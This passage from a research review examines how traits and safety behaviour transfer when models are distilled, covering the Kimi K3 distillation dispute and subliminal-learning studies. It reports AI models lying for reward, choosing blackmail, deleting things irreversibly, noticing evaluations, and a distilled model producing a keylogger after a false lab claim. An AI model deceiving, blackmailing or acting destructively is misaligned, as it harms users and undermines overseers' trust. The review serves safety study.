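Another possible explanation is that some of the answers really came from Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests, most of them to Opus models, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It also says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. It similarly accuses DeepSeek of picking out users of certain coding tools and sending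 their requests to Claude Opus.

If this is true, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service might sometimes have been testing Claude. A decision to stop forwarding requests would then explain the change between 17 and 20 July just as well as a new system prompt line telling the model that it is Kimi would. Anthropic didn't publish the requests or the dates of the ten-day period, so its account can't be matched to the test on 17 July.

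Forwarding can't easily explain what happened with an earlier model, Kimi K2.5. In *返回的内容为claude的思考过程的数据格式*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user tzzhangyajun reported that when asked to draw an elephant, the model replied in the format of Claude's reasoning at least 60% of the time and included a Claude model name. The request shows that the user had chosen Together, an American company that runs its own copies of open models, so Moonshot could not have redirected it. The user gave only one example request, but another user reported the same problem and said the model kept claiming to be Claude.

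Forwarding also doesn't seem to explain one odd result of Greenblatt's probe. When he wrote the beginning of K3's answer and let the model continue, it sometimes produced a dated deployment label such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, the exact name by which a program requests one version of a model. Claude models reportedly don't produce their own current labels under the same conditions. Sonnet 4.5, for instance, calls itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is plausible because a new model's label is often settled after most of its training text was written. If Claude doesn't write the label, K3 probably didn't learn it from Claude's ordinary answers or get it by forwarding the request to Claude.

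The label does appear in the records around those answers. Anthropic's API returns it in a separate field with every response. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also writes the exact identifier into the system prompt, so a saved coding session would contain it at the start. Such sessions fit Anthropic's accusation in February that Moonshot had targeted coding and tool use when collecting data. A student trained on whole records, including the parts that Claude didn't write, could learn the label directly.

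The web is another possible source, since Anthropic lists these identifiers in its documentation and programmers copy them into public code. But OpenAI's dated identifiers are also common in public code, and according to a Hacker News commenter who summarised the results, K3 did this only with Claude's. If that is right, it suggests that the identifiers came from Claude's API records rather than general web text. This is probably the best sign that K3 learned from Claude, but it would be more convincing if someone tested several labs' identifiers with equally suggestive openings.

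The example also bears on a narrower dispute about which Claude model Moonshot used. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record. Fable had also been available for about three days in June, and a developer can add fine-tuning data near the end of a project, so the dates don't rule out that Moonshot used it. However, the identifier K3 produced belongs to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so it is evidence that K3 learned from records of Claude, but not that it learned from Fable.

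A mistaken name is easy to remove, whatever its source. ZenMux, a company that sells access to many models, appears to list the later Kimi K3.1 Pro in its *Data Explorer* as naming itself correctly 100% of the time. A few hundred training examples or a single line in the system prompt could achieve that without removing anything else the model had learned from Claude.

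## Prompted teachers compared with trained teachers

A student learns only from its teacher's text. If a teacher with a hidden instruction and a teacher with the same behaviour trained into its weights gave every answer the same probability, their students would differ only by chance. Whether the behaviour comes from a prompt or from training can therefore affect the student only if it leads to differences in the text. Experiments on subliminal learning are useful for finding such differences, because the researchers delete every answer that visibly shows the trait and then check whether the student picks it up anyway.

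### Owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to give a model a preference for owls, then asked it to write number sequences such as "285, 574, 384". They kept only replies that were plain lists in the right format, so none mentioned owls. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without the system prompt, and asked this student many differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

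The student chose owls much more often than the original model did, and more often than a control student trained on lists the model wrote without the prompt. The students named the owl over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% for a baseline, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Cloud and colleagues also looked for references to the traits that the filter might have missed, but neither other language models nor people reading the examples could reliably find any. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

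The team made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning a model on insecure code instead of prompting it. This teacher wrote step-by-step reasoning for maths problems, and the team kept only the correct solutions with harmless reasoning. Students trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through number sequences, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

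So a trait can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data whether the teacher got it from a prompt or from fine-tuning. These experiments can't show which source transfers more, because they used different traits, data and tests.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. Number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier checkpoint. An outside laboratory training its own model on Claude's answers doesn't start from Claude's weights, which limits what it could pick up through this effect. A company distilling its own model often does start from shared weights.

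### A theorem about trained teachers

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs were.

A simplified version shows why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after a little training. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some input change when its weights change slightly. On that input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student minimises the squared difference, a gradient step of size η changes its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

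Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap is never negative, and it is positive whenever training changed the teacher's output on that input. Even when the input is a request for random numbers, the student moves partly in the direction that made the teacher misaligned, because the same weights produce both the numbers and the misaligned output.

This doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer, since the student could follow the part of Δ that affects number lists and little else. Real students also take hundreds or thousands of steps, often with optimisers that rescale each step.

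The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment. A prompted teacher has the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero and the teacher's weights give the student no direction to move in. The student changes only because the prompt changed the teacher's outputs. If that change is *d*, the student's weights move by η*J*ᵀ*d*, but the theorem doesn't imply that this update will make the student prefer owls.

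The argument would apply again if some small change in the weights, Δ′, had nearly the same effect as the prompt. Then *d* would be about *J*Δ′, and training would move the student towards Δ′. For the student to develop a preference for owls, Δ′ would have to reproduce the prompt's effect on questions about animals as well as on requests for numbers.

### Why a prompt can have the same effect

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found evidence for something like this in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They measured the average change that a prompt about loving cats made to a model's internal activations while it read requests for numbers. This average is a steering vector, and adding a fixed vector to the activations is much like changing a few weights.

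Removing the vector from a prompted teacher as it wrote its numbers left the students with almost none of the preference. The preference did transfer when the vector replaced the prompt. The students of prompted teachers had developed a similar vector of their own, and undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the effect.

This also helps to explain why some traits don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector never made the untrained model name the animal, and none of the four transferred. But one vector can't reproduce everything a prompt does. The cat prompt made the model better at predicting the cat teacher's numbers, and adding the cat vector at a single position produced only about 32% of that improvement.

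Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, reached a partly conflicting result with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Students of steered teachers copied the steering vector, most closely at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of prompted teachers learned the same animal preference but didn't develop a matching vector. One reason may be that the vector came from requests such as "Tell me about cats" rather than from the effect of the system prompt itself.

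That wouldn't explain their other test, in which they froze the student and trained only a single vector on the teacher's numbers. The method worked very well for steered teachers but failed for prompted ones. The steering-vector account is well supported for the models Blank and colleagues used, but it may not apply to every prompted teacher.

The student's own system prompt also affects whether it shows a trait it has learned. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a line in the students' input identifying them as ChatGPT. In one setting, the students chose wolves 97.9% of the time when the test included that line, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. The untrained model chose them 8.9% of the time. A safety test that used a different system prompt from the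 one in training could therefore miss a trait the student had learned.

### The same trait from different sources

Blank and colleagues come closest to directly comparing prompting with fine-tuning, using the same base model, preference for cats and number task for both. Students of the prompted teacher named cats 67.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original model. Students of a teacher fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers about its favourite animal named cats 19.2% of the time.

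However, the 19.2% came after nine passes through the training data, while the main experiments with prompted teachers used two. More training isn't necessarily an advantage, since the team saw weaker results when they extended the main experiments to ten passes. They also didn't match how strongly the two teachers preferred cats, so the prompted teacher's preference may have been stronger.

The teachers' outputs give some reason to expect a difference. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave two small models the same traits by prompting and by fine-tuning. A teacher prompted to love lions wrote more numbers of 700 or above than a neutral teacher, and one prompted to love snails wrote more numbers below 300. Across 28 animals, the numbers tended to be larger for heavier and faster animals.

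Fine-tuning had a narrower effect. It mainly made the model more likely to write the first fragment of the animal's name, such as "qu" for quoll, and the increase was about the same whether the training sentences expressed liking or disliking. This may be specific to training on short sentences that name an animal. Training a model on long documents about its values could easily teach it something richer.

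When Kim and Choi banned the character that a prompted teacher overused most, the teacher began to overuse another one in 102 of 192 combinations of trait and output format. Fine-tuned teachers showed no measurable overuse even without a ban. But all the student results came from prompted teachers, so the study shows only that the source of a trait can change the teacher's text.

The student doesn't necessarily learn from the differences that are easiest to see. Kim and Choi evened out the average size of the numbers from two teachers, and transfer didn't measurably fall. Transfer fell by about half when they instead blocked the parts of the model that carried the trait into its output.

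Results differ on whether prompting or steering a teacher has the larger effect on its student. Hadley and Gultepe found that prompting had the larger effect on Llama, whose students named the target animal almost every time, and that steering had a slightly larger effect on Gemma. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that steering worked better on all four of their models, and that prompting had a clear effect on only one.

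Morgulis and Hewitt also tested harmful statements, such as "You should rob a store". Steered teachers made their students more likely to produce these statements, though the probabilities stayed low, and prompted teachers had no such effect. But Morgulis and Hewitt steered as strongly as they could without spoiling the number lists, so the steered teachers may just have been more biased than the prompted ones. Hadley and Gultepe tuned the training settings separately for each kind of teacher, which also makes their comparison less reliable.

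### An agent that learned to delete

Animal preferences have little to do with safety, but *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) studied an unsafe habit in AI agents, which act by calling tools. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless jobs, such as producing reports, and the researchers discarded every plan that used a deletion tool or a related word.

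Students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The students' rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs.

Part of this increase came from the form of the plans, which were short and went straight to a single action. A student that acts at once will sometimes delete things, whatever its teacher prefers. To measure this effect, the researchers trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks with every deletion replaced by a reversible action. Its students chose a destructive action 6.9% of the time. The gap between 6.9% and 35.5% is better evidence than the full increase that the preference itself transferred.

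The gap remained when the agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect. Students of the deleting teacher permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for students of the reversible teacher and 6.4% for the original model. Students usually obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion.

Another experiment used a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions. On tasks where deletion was the correct response, its students still chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. A student can therefore learn caution from a trained teacher and apply it even where it leads to the wrong action. The students may simply have imitated the reversible actions in their training data, because the filter removed destructive actions but left reversible ones in.

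Another teacher was trained to delete things only when a trigger phrase was present. Its students didn't inherit this conditional habit, but the teacher itself had learned it only partly. In one run, it chose destructive actions 18.4% of the time with the phrase and 6.0% without it. The result is therefore weak evidence that conditional behaviour is harder to pass on through unrelated data. A triggered safety prompt also acts on requests that the student usually sees, which gives the student much more to learn from than filtered plans do.

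### Teachers with weaker refusals

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) used steering to make teachers less likely to refuse requests. They found the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and subtracted it at several strengths. Each teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless requests. The researchers trained students of the same model on those answers and tested them on 100 harmful requests.

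The transfer ratio compares the student's loss of safety with the teacher's:

τ = (unsafe rate of the steered teacher's student − unsafe rate of the control student) ÷ (unsafe rate of the steered teacher − unsafe rate of the unsteered teacher).

The control student learned from the unsteered teacher's answers, so the ratio excludes any loss of safety caused by fine-tuning on harmless text alone. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and 1 means the student lost as much safety as its teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

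| Model | No steering | Strength 0.10 | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.20 | Strength 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-2 student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama-2 transfer ratio | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

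Llama-2 students stayed safe until their teacher had almost stopped refusing, while Qwen2.5 students became steadily less safe. At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's answers were incoherent, which makes the last column less reliable for Llama-2.

I doubt all of this is subliminal. The requests were harmless, but the researchers didn't remove visible differences between the answers. A teacher with weaker refusals may give fewer warnings or wrongly refuse fewer harmless questions, and the student could copy that directly. The experiment also lacked a control teacher steered in a random direction, which would show how much of the damage could come from any disturbance to the model.

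Still, the result matters for hidden safeguards that use steering vectors, because a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher could learn some of their effect. The safeguard Anthropic withdrew from Fable 5 may have been of this kind. But this experiment removed caution, and added caution might transfer at a different rate.

### Students that call themselves Claude

In another 2026 experiment, a trait passed from one model family to another. Researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several commercial models and dropped any question or answer that named a model or company. They fine-tuned open models on the rest, then asked the fine-tuned models 22 questions about their identity, eight times each.

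The base model OLMo-3-32B called itself Claude in 2.8% of its answers after training on human-written answers, and in 52.8% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4. Training on answers from GPT-4o raised the rate at which it claimed to be a GPT model from 45.5% to 70.5%. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

OLMo doesn't share weights with Claude or GPT-4o, so the theorem can't explain this. The researchers suggest that OLMo's pretraining data already included many conversations with these assistants. Text that sounds like Claude usually comes from something that calls itself Claude, so a student trained to write that way may adopt the name as well. This fits the finding that students usually named an older and more widely discussed model than their teacher.

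To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" language, such as "Brazil have Rio de Janeiro", and remove the original formatting. In two of the three students, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 percentage points of the original 66-point increase, so style probably explains most of the effect but not all. The researchers trained each student only once, so the smaller differences could be chance.

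A student can also take on its teacher's name while keeping its old views. One Qwen model called itself Claude in 40.3% of its answers after training on Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human-written ones. The Sonnet-trained version still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China every time the researchers asked, while Sonnet 4 described the island's status as contested. Kimi K3's claims to be Claude are therefore poor evidence that it shares Claude's values.

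If students copy a teacher's traits mainly through its style, it may matter little whether that style came from a prompt or from training. A hidden instruction that makes a teacher sound like a very cautious assistant could lead a student from another model family to adopt other habits it associates with such assistants. None of these researchers tested this.

Traits can pass between models through the selection of training data as well as through style. Hu and colleagues started with existing pairs of better and worse answers, scored each pair by how much a hidden prompt increased a teacher's preference for the better answer, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. The prompt affected only which pairs were kept, but students trained on them picked up its trait, even when they were based on a different model from the teacher.

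### The missing experiment on safety

None of these experiments compares prompted and trained teachers on safety behaviour while keeping everything else the same. Blank and colleagues' design comes closest, but they studied a preference for cats. Dang and colleagues used only fine-tuned teachers, and Konig and colleagues only steered ones. Work on prompt distillation shows that hidden safety instructions can transfer when the answers show the behaviour, but it doesn't include a trained teacher with matching behaviour.

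The missing experiment would make three teachers from one model. One would receive a safety instruction in its prompt, another would be trained to behave the same way, and the third would get the behaviour from a steering vector. The researchers would adjust the teachers until they refused the same requests at the same rates and answered other requests with similar caution. Otherwise, the effect of a stronger prompt could be mistaken for an advantage of prompted teachers in general.

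Each teacher would then answer the same requests. One set of students would train on answers to sensitive questions, where the caution is visible, and another on filtered answers to unrelated questions. Some students would start from the teacher's base model and some from a different one. Prompting, training and steering can each change a model's style for reasons unrelated to safety, so each kind of teacher would need its own control, such as a neutral prompt, training on neutral text or steering in a random direction. The tests should include several system prompts, given how much these changed the results for wolves.

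The experiment would need many training runs. In Dang and colleagues' main experiment, the standard deviation between runs was about 26 percentage points. With that much variation, researchers would need roughly 26 students per teacher, rather than the three that Dang and colleagues used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference.

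## How much of a teacher's trained-in safety its students keep

In its February post, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "are unlikely to retain those safeguards", so dangerous abilities could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". One skeptical reader asked how distilling a censored model could produce an uncensored one. Another had assumed Anthropic was letting Chinese laboratories copy Claude in the hope that their models would behave more like it.

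The two sides may partly have meant different things by safeguards. Classifiers and blocking stay on Anthropic's servers, so a copy lacks them unless its developer builds its own. It is unclear whether a student also fails to pick up the teacher's trained-in values, and Anthropic reported no test of this in its post. In October, Anthropic made a narrower claim, that distilled models have "in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards". A released model's safety depends on its developer's own safety work as well as on what the model copied.

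Distillation can make a student more or less cautious. The student can learn from the teacher's refusals if the buyer keeps them in the training data, but if the buyer deletes them, as in the earlier worked example, training pushes it toward answering every request. The effect also depends on the student's earlier training, because a model that already refuses well can lose more of that ability than one that never learned to refuse.

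### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Training on answers that have nothing to do with safety can make a student less safe. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small assistant models from larger ones in the same families. The developers of all three students had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. The distillation used about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers, and the training loss gave equal weight to matching those answers and matching the teacher's token probabilities.

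The researchers also trained the same students without a teacher, using only the reference answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests each student complied with, on the test where distillation changed that share most.

| Student and test | Before training | Reference answers only | Reference answers and teacher | With teacher, no chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
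| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Fine-tuning on harmless text weakened Gemma's and Qwen's refusals about as much without a teacher as with one. Only Llama did clearly worse with a teacher. On the other tests, the changes were mostly much smaller, and on two of the four, Llama and Gemma still complied with less than 10% of the requests.

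The last column concerns the format of the training text. A chat model normally receives a conversation with special markers that show where each turn begins. Students trained without these markers kept more of their caution, even though every test used the markers. They also improved less at ordinary tasks.

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their figures don't clearly support this. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by about 2 points when only the student's text had the markers, by about 1 point when only the teacher's did, and by 35 points when both did. The first two increases may be small simply because a student learns less from a teacher that uses a different format.

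This kind of erosion explains how copying a cautious model could produce an incautious one. The student can lose caution it already had while learning none from the teacher. Any caution the student does copy would presumably be at risk in the same way if a developer later fine-tuned the student for customer service or coding.

Training on a teacher's refusals can also backfire. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to protect students against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. The students learned from OpenAI's o1-mini and became less safe. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini 3.1% of the time, and the study suggests that distillation magnified this small weakness. It also raises the possibility that the students forgot some of their earlier safety training, which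 seems at least as likely given what happened to Gemma and Qwen.

### A Qwen model distilled from Claude

One comparison of a Claude-distilled model with the model it was built from seems to support Anthropic's claim. Rork (2026), a consultant, tested crow-9b, a version of Qwen3.5 9B that its maker had distilled from Claude Opus 4.6. Rork ran it and the ordinary Qwen3.5 9B on the same computer and asked both for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types.

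Crow began with a weak refusal and some sample code that didn't work. Its third answer, after Rork claimed to be working in an isolated lab, contained a working program. The ordinary Qwen refused every time, even when Rork tried further arguments. Rork attributes the difference to Crow's training data, which consisted of reasoning, code and analysis. Without refusals in the data, Crow could learn Claude's habit of adding warnings but not when to refuse.

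The explanation is reasonable, but the test used only a few prompts on one afternoon, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 co-wrote the post. A bigger problem is that somebody may have removed Crow's refusals on purpose. The names of Crow's download files begin with "Qwen3.5-9B-heretic-v2". Mosaic Theory's *The Distillation Pipeline Is Open for Business* (2026) mentions several "HERETIC" models in a wave of Claude-distilled Qwen releases, and says that people were editing the refusals out of such models' weights. A fair test would compare Crow with the same edited Qwen before it learned from Claude.

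### Students of DeepSeek-R1, before and after

DeepSeek released six students along with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It made them by training Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares each student's answers to risky questions in Chinese with those of the assistant version of the model it came from. In the table, a responsible answer is one that gives the user positive guidance.

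| Model | Refusals | Responsible answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 59.0% → 59.0% | 49.2% → 47.1% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 64.2% → 60.5% | 62.2% → 49.0% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.7% → 59.4% | 44.7% → 50.8% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.9% → 59.4% | 63.7% → 50.5% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63.7% → 62.9% | 63.3% → 52.7% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
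| Llama-3.3 70B | 52.5% → 55.1% | 50.3% → 53.8% | 6.9% → 3.5% |
| Average | 60.7% → 59.4% | 55.6% → 50.7% | 5.6% → 3.1% |

On average, the students refused about as often as the assistant models, but gave fewer responsible answers and fewer harmful ones. The students were also more alike than the assistant models, which makes sense if they all learned from the same examples. They didn't match their teacher, R1. Zhang and colleagues' averages with and without R1 imply that it refused about 68% of the questions and gave harmful answers to less than 1%.

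Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally made the models less safe. However, DeepSeek lists Llama-3.3 70B as the only student that started from an assistant model. The other five started from pretrained models without assistant training, so they can't have lost the safety training of the assistant models in the table. They probably learned much of their refusing from DeepSeek's examples, in which case the figures look more like students gaining safety from their teacher than losing it. For the 70B model, the only one with a before-and-after comparison, refusals rose slightly and harmful answers fell by half.

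The team then fine-tuned the students on about 50,000 more examples, mixing safety and reasoning data. Average refusals rose to 66.9%, responsible answers rose to 65.9%, and harmful answers fell to 1.6%. Reasoning scores barely fell. A developer that wants a cautious student can therefore add much of the caution itself, with far less data than DeepSeek used for the distillation. This makes it hard to tell how much of a finished model's caution came from its teacher.

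### Seven models with other names

The researchers who asked Kimi K3 its name in July 2026 also wanted to know whether models that sometimes call themselves Claude behave like Claude. They reasoned that a model trained on enough of Claude's text might have learned Claude as a separate character, which the prompt "You are Claude" would bring out. If the model had learned only the name, the prompt shouldn't change its behaviour.

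In one test, three Chinese models (Kimi K3, Qwen3-235B and Zhipu's GLM 5.2) and four American ones (Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) received either a one-line system prompt assigning them an identity or no system prompt. Most accepted whatever name they were given, but Kimi K3 accepted "Claude" only five times out of ten.

One part of the study measured deception in five invented situations where lying would earn a reward. In one, a hiring manager claims to have asked the model half an hour earlier to summarise a 50-page document, which does not exist, and will hire only candidates who say they finished. Without a system prompt, GLM lied in 63% to 69% of its answers across all five situations, and in the hiring situation it made up a summary.

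GLM's rate of lying fell to 22% when the prompt told it that it was Claude. The rate was 20% to 40% when the prompt called it a helpful assistant, ChatGPT or GLM, and 43% when the prompt contained only the date. These controls suggest that most of the improvement came from having a system prompt that described an assistant, whatever its name, rather than from Claude's honesty. When told it was Claude, GLM was also no closer to the real Claude than to GPT-5.2.

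Kimi lied in about 1% of 120 answers with no prompt, 0% when told it was Kimi, and 1% when told it was Claude. Claude and GPT-5.2 also had lying rates near zero. Qwen lied less when told it was Claude, but Llama's lying rate rose from 74% to 87% and Gemma's from 87% to 97%. The researchers suggest that Llama and Gemma may have treated the identity line as a cue to play along with the scenario.

The team also counted words and punctuation that might identify Claude. The table shows the percentage of answers containing each one. The "with you" column covers phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" at the start of an honest answer.

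| Model | "With you" opening | "Genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 92 |
| GLM, no prompt | 12 | 28 | 11 | 54 |
| GLM as Claude | 42 | 69 | 61 | 93 |
| Kimi, no prompt | 11 | 56 | 21 | 95 |
| Kimi as Claude | 11 | 48 | 23 | 92 |

GLM's style changed with the name, but it overdid the imitation. It wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, a phrase Claude almost never used in this test. GLM seems to have learned a stereotype of how Claude talks, and some of that may have come from web text about Claude rather than from Claude's answers. Kimi's style hardly changed. The researchers concluded that GLM has a separate Claude character, while any Claude text in Kimi's training has blended into its one default character. This part of the study is exploratory because the researchers picked the style markers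 by hand.

Political censorship showed more clearly where a restriction is stored. The team asked about six topics that are sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and Taiwan, 48 times in each condition. Qwen gave the official Chinese position every time, whatever name or location the prompt assigned it, so its censorship is in the weights. GLM answered freely 17% of the time by default and 85% when told it was Claude. Naming a Western laboratory as its developer raised the rate to between 62% and 81%, compared with 27% for one in Beijing. GLM's weights evidently contain both ways of answering, and the prompt affects which one it gives.

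Moonshot's service returned an error for 40 of the 48 requests to Kimi before they reached the model. The researchers describe this as censorship by an outside filter. That is correct for five of the topics, but it doesn't show that Kimi's weights are free of censorship. The filter let through questions about Xinjiang, and Kimi gave the official position on all of them.

### Why behaving like Claude doesn't show inheritance

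Kimi may have learned its honesty from Claude, but several other explanations fit equally well. GPT-5.2 was just as honest in the same test. On personality questionnaires, Kimi's answers were statistically indistinguishable from Claude's on seven of eight traits. GLM's answers were nearly as close to Claude's, even though GLM lied far more often than Kimi. These tests mostly identify a type of assistant that many companies are trying to build. The "with you" opening distinguishes Claude from GPT-5.2 much better, and Kimi used it about an eighth as often as Claude did.

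Kimi may also have had several teachers. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok models as well as Claude. Moonshot could also have added its own safety training. Only Moonshot could isolate Claude's contribution, by training a second Kimi on the same data with Claude's answers removed. Without that experiment, an odd mistake or preference that Kimi shared only with Claude would be better evidence of Claude's influence than honesty would.

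The 1% figure may not hold under other conditions. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 on a scenario that tempted it to choose blackmail and on its honesty under pressure. Through Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and the company's filter active, K3 chose blackmail in 4% of runs and scored 0.94 for honesty. With the published weights on another company's servers, reasoning off and no filter, it chose blackmail in 22% to 26% of runs and scored 0.51 for honesty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose blackmail and scored 0.85 for honesty.

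Agarwal changed the reasoning and the filter together, so we can't tell from the audit which of them mattered. The July study used Kimi with its reasoning on because Moonshot's service doesn't let users turn it off. The researchers also tested GLM with reasoning on, and it still lied often. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't make a model honest, but we don't know how honest Kimi would be without it.

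K3 also seems to have recognised the tests. Agarwal read 100 runs by hand, and in every one K3 wrote that it was being evaluated. In 53 of them it named Anthropic, which published the original blackmail scenario. But recognising a test didn't guarantee good behaviour. With reasoning off, K3 showed awareness of being tested in 91% of the blackmail runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter.

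K3's published weights did well on ordinary refusals, refusing 86.5% of unsafe requests and only 4% of harmless ones that resembled them. If K3 is largely a copy of American models, it is a counterexample to the idea that such copies lack protections. But the audit can't show whether the refusals came from a teacher or from Moonshot.

### Copying cautious answers without the reasons

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that early models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style but closed "little to none" of the gap in factual accuracy outside their training data, according to a summary by Hetzscholdt (2026) in *Western startups, sovereign-AI projects such as Singapore’s Qwen-based SEA-LION variant*. Today's students start from much stronger models and often learn from reasoning traces as well as answers, so the finding is now weak evidence about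 their abilities. A student could still have a similar problem with safety if it learns to sound careful without learning what to be careful about.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some requests, whether R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused could depend on the first sentence of its reasoning. Opening sentences with much the same meaning consistently led to different outcomes. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually over the reasoning trace. The paper suggests that a student trained to imitate traces may pick up the form of deliberation without all of its function, but it presents this as one possible cause because the two models differ in many other ways.

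A teacher's reasoning may also be a poor training example even when the answer is safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students trained on R1's safe answers still gave harmful ones. R1's reasoning traces often contained risky patterns, such as never considering safety. Removing every trace with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data.

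Safety reasoning in the training data can still help make a student safer. When *ThinkSafe* removed it from the refusal data, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 44.4% for the 7-billion-parameter R1 student and from 19.1% to 33.7% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

A safer teacher doesn't always produce a safer student. Pathmanathan and Huang found that larger teachers gave safer answers, but some were worse than smaller teachers at making particular students safe. A student that answered a request unsafely would often answer the same request safely in more than half of eight attempts. Pathmanathan and Huang reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average by picking the attempt whose internal activations least resembled the original model's. This suggests that the unsafe answers came from the original model.

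### What sort of character would give this answer?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one theory of why reasons matter. A pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of characters because its training text was written by and about many kinds of people. On this account, assistant training selects and refines one of these characters. Training the assistant on an answer to a request makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

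Suppose a student trains on an answer that leaves out quantities when someone asks about mixing cleaning products. That answer alone fits a character who cares about the user, wants to avoid blame, or is following a rule. If the answer also explains that the fumes can injure people in a small bathroom, concern for the user becomes a more likely explanation, and the student is more likely to give quantities when doing so would prevent an accident.

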